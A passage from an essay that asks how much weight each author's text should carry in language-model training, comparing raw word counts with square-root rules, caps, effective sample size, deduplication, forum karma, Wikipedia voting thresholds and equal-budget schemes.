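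Angell and Huseby take feelings into account a little more, because they count how important an interest is to the person who has it as well as how much the decision affects it. But someone whose interests the decision doesn't affect still gets no vote, however much they care. Ana would deserve 10,000 times Chloe's weight only if the bypass affected her 10,000 times as much.

Weighting by stakes also protects people who can't speak for themselves. A child born next year might live beside the bypass for eighty years. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees use the share of power that belongs to people who can't yet use it. In a corpus, a child who has written nothing has no share for a trustee to use.

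People whom a decision hardly affects may not bother to take part, so silence can sometimes bring the result closer to what people's stakes would justify, as in the models of voluntary voting. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn that important interests can also go unrepresented this way, and the amount of text doesn't show which silent people have little at stake and which have important interests.

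Unequal votes may still raise Kolodny's worry about hierarchy even if stakes justify them. Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, argues that they need not, because people whose votes have different weights can still relate as moral, epistemic and social equals. For example, if Chloe gets two votes on the bypass because it would pass her house, that doesn't imply that Ben's judgement is worse than hers, and next month he may get two votes on a change to his own street. *Democracy and Social Equality* goes further, arguing that political inequality is at best contingently related to social inequality.

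Bengtson defends only weights based on stakes, and he gives race as an example of a wrong basis. Giving Chloe less weight because she writes less isn't insulting, as it would be if the reason were her race, but she still has little reason to accept it. *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* defends the intuition that unequal power needs special justification. If that intuition is right, anyone who wants to give Ana 10,000 times as much influence as Chloe has to justify it, and Chloe doesn't have to prove that she deserves an equal share. The arguments from expertise and effort support far smaller differences.

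### Have silent people given up their say?

If everyone is free to write, it may not matter what the volume of a person's text measures. People who stay silent may have waived their say, like citizens who don't vote. On this view, nobody has wronged Chloe, because she could have written a million words too.

The argument has a respectable basis. Wodak (2024) says in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* that most philosophers who defend political equality, including Kolodny, want people to have equal opportunities for influence, not equal influence. Wodak quotes Harry Brighouse's example of Julian, who has boundless enthusiasm for public life, and Sandy, who would rather hone his psychic talents. Brighouse sees nothing wrong with Julian ending up with more influence. If writing were equally easy for everyone, the same might seem true of Ana and Chloe.

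But people can't waive a claim they don't know they have. Most authors didn't know they were influencing a model, so Chloe didn't choose 100 words as her share of that influence. People who wrote nothing didn't know either. If a council decided on the bypass at a meeting it had never announced, it couldn't reasonably claim that everyone who stayed home had given up their say.

The waiver argument may have more force for text written from now on, because many people now know that companies train models on public text. It doesn't justify the weight of older text, which developers still use. Even people who know about training may stay silent for reasons other than giving up their say. Athenian jurors commonly voted in secret by the mid-fifth century BC, and Schwartzberg suggests that secrecy may have protected them from bribes and threats. A bus driver whose employer wants the bypass can safely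 vote against it in a secret ballot, but he could lose his job for opposing it in a public post. His silence online doesn't waive his claim to be heard.

Brighouse's example is also less like volume weighting than it first appears. Julian can canvass, make speeches and persuade his neighbours, but on election day he still has one vote. His enthusiasm gives him more influence in Dworkin's sense, but not more impact. If Sandy stays at home, every other vote cast counts for slightly more, by the same amount, whereas if he leaves a corpus, most of his share goes to whoever has written the most.

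Wodak thinks equal opportunity isn't enough even in elections. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens in Australia had the right to vote in federal elections but, unlike other citizens, were not legally required to. Overall turnout was about 95% because voting was compulsory. Wodak argues that the exemption didn't reduce their opportunity to vote, but did reduce their actual influence and so made them less politically equal. Historians he cites say legislators worried about a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to affect a result.

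Wodak argues that the injustice was not simply racial discrimination, because if a government had exempted people at random, they would still have had a complaint about political inequality. That is debatable, since some of them might have felt lucky, and he admits his case may be inconclusive. He also says the state has to do less to secure equality outside the ballot box, where some people are more passionate or persuasive than others. His argument therefore gives Chloe only limited support if she knew the rules and chose not to write. The lack of notice is a more serious problem for the waiver argument, because it applies even if people have a claim only to equal opportunity.

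### Have prolific writers earned more influence?

Another defence is that prolific writers have earned their influence by building the stock of text that everyone now uses. Without writers there would be no language models, and Ana supplied 10,000 times as much text as Chloe. Similarly, in many open-source software projects, the people who do the work make most of the decisions, and those who only use the program have no vote.

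Aristotle considered an argument like this in the *Politics*. If people pooled their money in a business, it would be unfair for someone who put in one coin out of a hundred to have the same share as someone who put in the other ninety-nine. Aristotle accepted that contribution matters, but he denied that a city is a business of this kind. He thought a city exists so that people can live well, and that those who contribute most to that deserve the larger share of political power, whatever they have paid.

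Open-source projects don't usually give people votes in proportion to how much code they write either. Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, admits people as voting members after they have shown useful work. Each member then has one vote in electing the project leader, whether they look after one program or a hundred. Maintainers also review changes before accepting them, so submitting ten thousand lines of unnecessary code doesn't earn anyone influence, and sometimes the best way to improve a project is to delete code. People who dislike a project's decisions can copy its code and start their own version, but hardly anyone who dislikes a model's answers about the bypass can afford to train another model.

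Shareholders are a closer comparison, because they usually get votes in proportion to what they put in. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat this as an example of power in proportion to stakes. A shareholder with more shares loses more if the company fails. Ana's posts don't give her that kind of stake, since she loses nothing extra if a model misleads people about the road.

A contribution can also deserve a reward without giving the contributor a larger say. A bricklayer who lays most of the bricks in a town hall deserves to be paid for them, but doesn't get extra votes on the council that meets there. Writers may deserve money or credit for text that makes a model more useful, and it would be reasonable to give more to those who supply more good text.

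People who build something together can often agree to let the hardest workers make the decisions. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny that joining freely justifies any distribution of power, because members may lose a lot by leaving. The case for letting the contributors decide is weaker still when the decision affects people who never joined, and a model's answer about the bypass could affect everyone who lives nearby.

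Contributing more text is a better argument for a bigger say when the decision is about the text itself. If writers were negotiating with a company over whether it could train on their work, Ana could fairly ask for a bigger say than Chloe, because the company would be using far more of her writing. That would not entitle her to a bigger say over where the town builds its roads.

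## What rules lie between raw volume and one person, one voice?

Ana can have more influence than Chloe without having 10,000 times as much. If expertise or effort justifies some extra weight for prolific writers, a developer could use a concave rule, under which each additional word adds less weight than the one before.

One such rule weights each person by the square root of their word count. A developer could apply it by multiplying the training penalty on each of Ana's words by 0.001, each of Ben's by 0.01 and each of Chloe's by 0.1. A cruder rule is a cap, which counts a writer's words in full up to a limit and ignores the rest.

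| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Chance of "mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw volume | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.01% | 89% |
| Square root of words | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 83% |
| Cap at 10,000 words | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% | 55% |
| Equal weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40% |

The square-root rule multiplies Chloe's share by about 90, but Ana still has nine-tenths of the influence. Of these four rules, only equal weight makes "blessing" the more likely word.

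The cap helps Ben a lot and Chloe very little, and its effect depends on where the developer sets it. A cap of 100 words would give all three writers the same weight, but it would also discard 99.99% of what Ana wrote, including anything she knew about drainage. A strict cap on every subject would lose developers a lot of text, and they want as much as they can get. On Naver, for example, the most active 1% of commenters wrote roughly half of the comments.

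### How much does another post reveal?

Statistics offers a less arbitrary way to choose the curve. Suppose a developer wants to know what people in the town think on average, and treats each post as a noisy reading of its author's outlook. Two posts by Ana will usually be more alike than a post by Ana and one by a stranger. Let *r* be the correlation between two posts by the same person. Ana's posts are no more alike than posts by different people if *r* is 0, and each one repeats the first if *r* is 1.

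Now average *n* posts by one person, each with variance *σ*². The variance of their sum has *n* terms of *σ*², one for each post, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rσ*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

The average of *m* posts by *m* unrelated people has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent posts one person's *n* posts are worth:

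$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the *effective sample size*. Survey researchers use the same formula when they interview several people in one village, because their answers tend to be alike.

At 100 words a post, Ana has written 10,000 posts, Ben 100 and Chloe one. If *r* is 0.1, their posts count as about 10.0, 9.2 and 1 independent posts. Ana's first ten posts count as 5.3 independent ones, and the other 9,990 add only 4.7. Her total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 10, however much she writes.

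| Correlation *r* | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 65.9% | 33.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 45.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 40.2% | 39.8% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Raw volume and equal weight are the two extremes of one family of rules. Raw volume is right if a person's thousandth post adds as much information as a post by someone new, and equal weight is right if the thousandth post adds none.

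The values of *r* here are illustrations, and the right value surely varies between writers. It is low for an engineer who posts a new traffic count every month and high for someone who keeps rewording the same complaint. The rule therefore accommodates the expertise defence by giving more weight to writers who keep adding something new. But the developer has to estimate *r* from the posts, which is harder than counting words.

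Weighting people by these effective sizes also estimates the town's average outlook with the least expected error, if people's outlooks are independent of one another and unrelated to how much they write. The second condition fails in cases like the walk-in office, where the people who need the office most find writing hardest. Equal weight is safer there, at least among the people who wrote anything.

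The calculation also assumes that the aim is to find the average *person's* view. Chloe gets 5% because one paragraph is weak evidence of what she thinks, so a developer who asked her nine more questions would have a reason to give her more weight.

Voting theory offers a separate justification for a square-root rule, but it doesn't carry over to posts. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2017) concludes that when countries of different sizes each send one delegate to a council, the delegates' votes should be proportional to the square roots of their countries' populations if everyone's preferences are independent. An older argument for this rule, for votes between two options, is that one voter's chance of tipping an evenly divided country shrinks with the square root of its population, so a delegate's weight must grow with that square root to give every citizen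 equal influence.

Kurz and colleagues call the result fragile. If people within a country tend to agree with each other and disagree with other countries, the fair weights move closer to being proportional to population. Agreement among one person's posts has the opposite effect, moving the weights towards equality between people. A million like-minded citizens each have a claim to be counted, but Ana has only one claim even if she writes a million like-minded posts.

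### What if Ana opens ten accounts?

The best argument for raw volume is that it makes it hard to gain influence by pretending to be several people. If Ana divides her million words among ten accounts, the total is still a million.

Under the square root, each of those accounts has a weight of about 316, so together they have 3,162 instead of 1,000. More generally, if weight is the word count raised to a power *a*, dividing the text equally among *k* accounts multiplies a writer's weight by

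$$k^{1-a}$$

With *a* = 1/2 and *k* = 10, that is about 3.2. Ana already has most of the influence, so opening ten accounts only raises her share from 90.1% to 96.6%. If Ben alone opens ten accounts, his share rises more, from 9.0% to 23.8%.

The fairer a rule looks, the more a writer can gain by cheating, which here means splitting her text across several accounts. Ten accounts multiply Ana's weight by 9.9 under the effective-sample rule with *r* at 0.1, and by 10 under the cap or equal weight. With 100 accounts of 10,000 words each, the cap would no longer reduce her weight.

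*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies the same problem in Bitcoin, where "miners" use computing power to compete for a reward and can open as many accounts as they like. The paper sets five conditions for dividing the reward. Nobody's share is negative, the shares add up to the whole reward, and a miner's name makes no difference. Nobody gains by splitting their computing power among several accounts, and a group can't make all its members better off by pooling their power in one account and sharing the proceeds in proportion to what each contributed. The only rule that satisfies all five conditions is to pay miners in proportion to their computing power.

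The condition against splitting is not enough to single out raw volume. Chen and colleagues show that shares proportional to the square of a miner's power also make splitting pointless. But squaring rewards pooling, since two residents with 10,000 words each would double their combined weight by posting under one name. It would also raise Ana's share to 99.99%, so it wouldn't help anyone who thinks she already has too much. Any rule that gives a writer less and less weight for each additional word rewards splitting.

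Ordinary voting has a similar difficulty. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, look for voting rules under which nobody gains by using extra names or by staying away. They prove that when voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can treat all the options alike. One rule that resists extra names is to build the bypass only if nobody objects, since a second objection from Ana adds nothing to her first, but this rule is heavily biased against building.

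Another practical advantage of raw volume is that it needs no record of who wrote what. A web corpus is full of anonymous comments, shared accounts and pages that copy other pages. To apply a square root or a cap, a developer would have to work out that the person who posts as "bypassblues" on one site also writes a signed column on another. Even if that were feasible, many people would object to an AI company linking their pseudonyms.

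The argument that raw volume protects against fake people is weaker than it looks, though, because the theorem about miners assumes their computing power is fixed. Miners have to spend money to add computing power, but a writer with a language model can produce a hundred times as much text for almost nothing. If Ben did so under his own name, his weight would rise a hundredfold under raw volume and tenfold under the square root, and wouldn't change under the 10,000-word cap.

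### Removing the copies

Developers already remove duplicate text, which limits volume without requiring them to know who wrote it. They do this partly because a model that sees the same passage many times tends to memorize it. In C4, a web corpus assembled by Google, one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times.

A common method breaks every page into overlapping runs of about five words and estimates what fraction of these runs two pages share. If the fraction is above a threshold, often around three-quarters, the developer keeps one page and discards the other.

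Deduplication answers the complaint about form letters and copied press releases. It also stops people from gaining influence by posting the same text from several accounts, though Ana's rewordings still count separately. But if 1,000 residents sign and post the same letter about the bypass, deduplication leaves one letter, even though 1,000 people agreed with it. People who find writing hard are probably the most likely to borrow someone else's words, so deduplication may take influence from the residents who had the least to begin with.

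Developers don't agree on how much duplicate text to remove. For FineWeb, an English corpus from 2024, the company Hugging Face removed near-copies within each of 96 snapshots of the web but not between snapshots, because it found that removing more didn't produce a better model. A page that stayed online for years could therefore appear many times. For the multilingual FineWeb2, described in 2025, the company removed copies across all the snapshots and then put some back. How often it repeated a page depended on how many copies the page had originally and how well pages with that many copies did in its quality filters. This method uses the number of copies as a rough clue to a page's value, which is more careful than counting every copy or counting only one.

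### More weight for small languages

Concave weighting is already standard practice for languages. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 times as much English as Yoruba. A model that sampled in proportion would hardly see any Yoruba, so developers raise each language's share *p* to a power *α* below 1 and rescale the results to add up to one:

$$q_l=\frac{p_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

Facebook's XLM-R (2019, 100 languages) and Google's mT5 (2020, 101 languages) were both trained with an *α* of 0.3. This reduces the ratio of 1,000 to 1 to about 8 to 1. If those two languages were the only ones, Yoruba's share would rise from 0.1% to 11%. The same exponent would give Ana 76% of the influence, Ben 19% and Chloe 5%.

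More recently, developers have varied the weights during training. For mmBERT, a 2025 model covering more than 1,800 languages, researchers at Johns Hopkins University lowered the exponent in steps from 0.7 to 0.3, which increased the share of smaller languages as training went on. TildeOpen's developers, who strictly filtered Russian text for their European model, alternated between giving each language an equal share and using the shares found in the data.

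Giving a small language a larger share of the training data means repeating the same few pages many times, and the model may memorize them instead of learning the language.

This practice partly answers the objection about language barriers, but it changes who has influence less than one might expect from the percentages. When someone asks a question in Yoruba, the mixture formula compares authors who write in Yoruba, and multiplying all their text by the same number leaves their shares unchanged. The benefit is that the model learns the language better. If one newspaper or ministry wrote most of the Yoruba text about roads, it would still dominate the answers, and the model would imitate it more fluently.

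### Heavier votes for trusted users

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives more weight to votes from established users. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the author collects the points as "karma". According to the table of vote strengths by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point at zero karma, 3 at 100, 9 at 10,000 and 16, the maximum, at 500,000.

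If each word earned one point of karma, Ana's strong vote would be worth 16, Ben's 9 and Chloe's 3, giving them 57%, 32% and 11% of the total. Differences in expertise could also justify a limit of roughly 16 to 1 under the log-odds weights.

Karma is a better sign of expertise than a word count, because other people have read the posts and liked them. But it still rewards quantity. A user with 5,000 comments that earned two points each has the same 10,000 karma as one with 100 posts that earned 100 points each. Users with a lot of karma also have heavier votes, which gives them an outsized say in who gets karma next. A group with a mistaken belief could keep promoting people who hold it.

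Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which has a similar system, disagree about whether this happens. *revisiting the karma system* argues that heavy votes let a fairly small number of people decide which threads everyone else sees, worsening groupthink. Defenders had earlier replied that the scale is roughly logarithmic, so nobody's vote could become too heavy. The writer was not reassured, because their own strong vote was already worth 5 points, and nearly 6, after fewer than a dozen top-level posts.

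In a later discussion, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant thinks the gap between 2 points for a new user and 8 for an established one is too wide, and suggests 4 or 5 for the latter. Another says that scaled votes help make moderating the forum sustainable, and agrees with most of the decisions to vote a post below zero. These are users' impressions, and a user who shares the heavy voters' outlook would be expected to agree with them. A better test would compare how often weighted and equal votes favor claims that later prove correct.

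A developer could borrow the idea by giving more weight to text that readers voted up, but this would work only on sites with voting and would count only the voters' judgement.

### One vote after 500 edits

A small share of Wikipedia's editors do most of the writing, but the site uses a threshold for voting instead of giving them most of the votes. In 2009, editors needed at least 150 edits to articles to vote for the Arbitration Committee, the panel that settles serious disputes on the site, according to The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper. The committee's elections still use individual ballots, and *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reports that editors were voting online for nine seats that winter.

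Wikipedia holds elections for administrators, who have extra technical powers. Its administrator elections page lists the voting requirement for May 2026 as typically 500 edits and 30 days of experience. Each editor who qualifies has one vote on each candidate, whether they have made 500 edits or a million. Bots, which make huge numbers of routine edits automatically, cannot vote.

Under a threshold rule, a certain volume of writing is taken as evidence that a person belongs to the community and knows roughly how it works, and writing more brings no extra influence. The 501st edit brings no more votes, so a compulsive editor has no more say than a moderate one who qualifies, and nobody has a reason to pile up trivial edits after qualifying. The main drawback is that people below the threshold have no say. With a threshold of 500 words, Ana and Ben would each have half of the influence and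 Chloe none. Someone with 499 edits has no vote, and neither do the millions of readers who rely on the encyclopedia but never change it.

Thresholds also make false accounts harder to use, since each one needs its own 500 edits and its own 30 days. But a person willing to make 5,000 small edits could still have ten votes, so Wikipedia has to police its elections. The voting software records each voter's internet address and browser details, and keeps them until 60 days after the election. Three trusted editors who have signed confidentiality agreements then look for duplicate votes and votes from "sockpuppets", extra accounts run by one person, and strike them out. This typically takes two to four days.

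That is a reasonable amount of work for one website's elections. A developer could not repeat it for a web corpus, however much time they had, because the corpus covers hundreds of millions of people on sites that never collected this information or deleted it long ago.

### The same budget for everyone

The rules so far depend on how much a person wrote. Another rule could give each person the same total weight and divide it among subjects in proportion to how much they write about each. Suppose Ana writes only about the bypass, Ben's 10,000 words on it are 1% of everything he has written, and Chloe's paragraph on it is half of the 200 words she has ever written. Their weights on the bypass would be 1, 0.01 and 0.5, so Ana would have 66% of the influence, Chloe 33% and Ben less than 1%.

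Like a fixed allowance of voting credits, this rule removes the advantage of writing quickly or tirelessly, because Ana gives up her influence over every other issue to have influence over the road.

In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl make the idea of equal budgets more exact. They measure a person's power by how much worse off everyone else is because that person took part, and require this to be the same for everybody. Each person can use their power on the issues that matter most to them, but changing an outcome uses more power when other people care a lot about the issue. A resident could use the same amount of power to have a large effect on the colour of the benches or a tiny effect on the bypass.

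When there is only one issue, their rule picks the median of what people want. If three residents want speed limits of 20, 30 and 60 miles an hour, the result is 30, and it stays at 30 if the third resident starts demanding 90. The average would rise from about 37 to about 47. On a single issue, their rule therefore removes the reward for exaggerating, while a word count or its square root does not.

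Immorlica and colleagues prove that such an outcome exists for large populations whose preferences have a particular mathematical form. They have not yet shown how to reach it when people might misreport what they want. The budget rule has more obvious problems when applied to text. A person who has written only one comment puts their whole budget behind it, even if they forgot about it the next day. The budget rule is also the easiest of these rules to cheat, because every new account comes with a full budget.

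### Asking people to write

Developers can avoid much of this trouble by asking people for text directly, because they then know who wrote each piece and can ask everyone for the same amount. *a million authors of alignment*, a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, suggests collecting stories from the public about how an AI assistant should behave. Developers would include these stories among the selected documents used in mid-training, a late stage of the prediction exercise.

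The proposal builds on experiments such as *Alignment Pretraining*, where text about well-behaved AI made models behave better. According to the proposal, developers have mostly used machine-written stories for this, which may be too alike, and which capable models may recognize as made up and discount. Projects that consult the public reach many different people but reduce what they say to ratings or short principles, and participants often feel that this leaves out what they meant. Mid-training could instead use people's stories in full.

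At 500 words each, a million stories would come to 500 million words, as much as the 5,000 novels Alexander imagined a single author writing. Few other texts would cover their subject, and they would come late in the model's training. It is less certain that they would work. The proposal calls these thoughts "pretty rudimentary" and notes that results with the largest models have been mixed.

The proposal to collect stories doesn't specify how to weight the authors. If people could send as many stories as they liked, a prolific writer would soon count for much more than the others. One story per person, with a word limit, would be close to one person, one voice, but the developer would have to check that each author was a real and separate person.

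*Where does one click to participate?* describes a similar scheme, the Kindness Project, which would gather writing about kindness for training. It argues that capturing core values requires contributions from "a broad span of humanity", but an open website attracts people who have heard of it, have time and like to write. Choosing people by lot and paying them for an hour of their time would reach many of the others. Interviewers could record people who can't write, in their own languages, and a developer could transcribe the recordings.

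Such a project could give Chloe as much say as Ana on how an AI should treat a grieving customer or a child who needs help with homework. But it would cover only the subjects that somebody thought to ask about, and AI developers are unlikely to commission a page from every resident on local issues such as a planned bypass.
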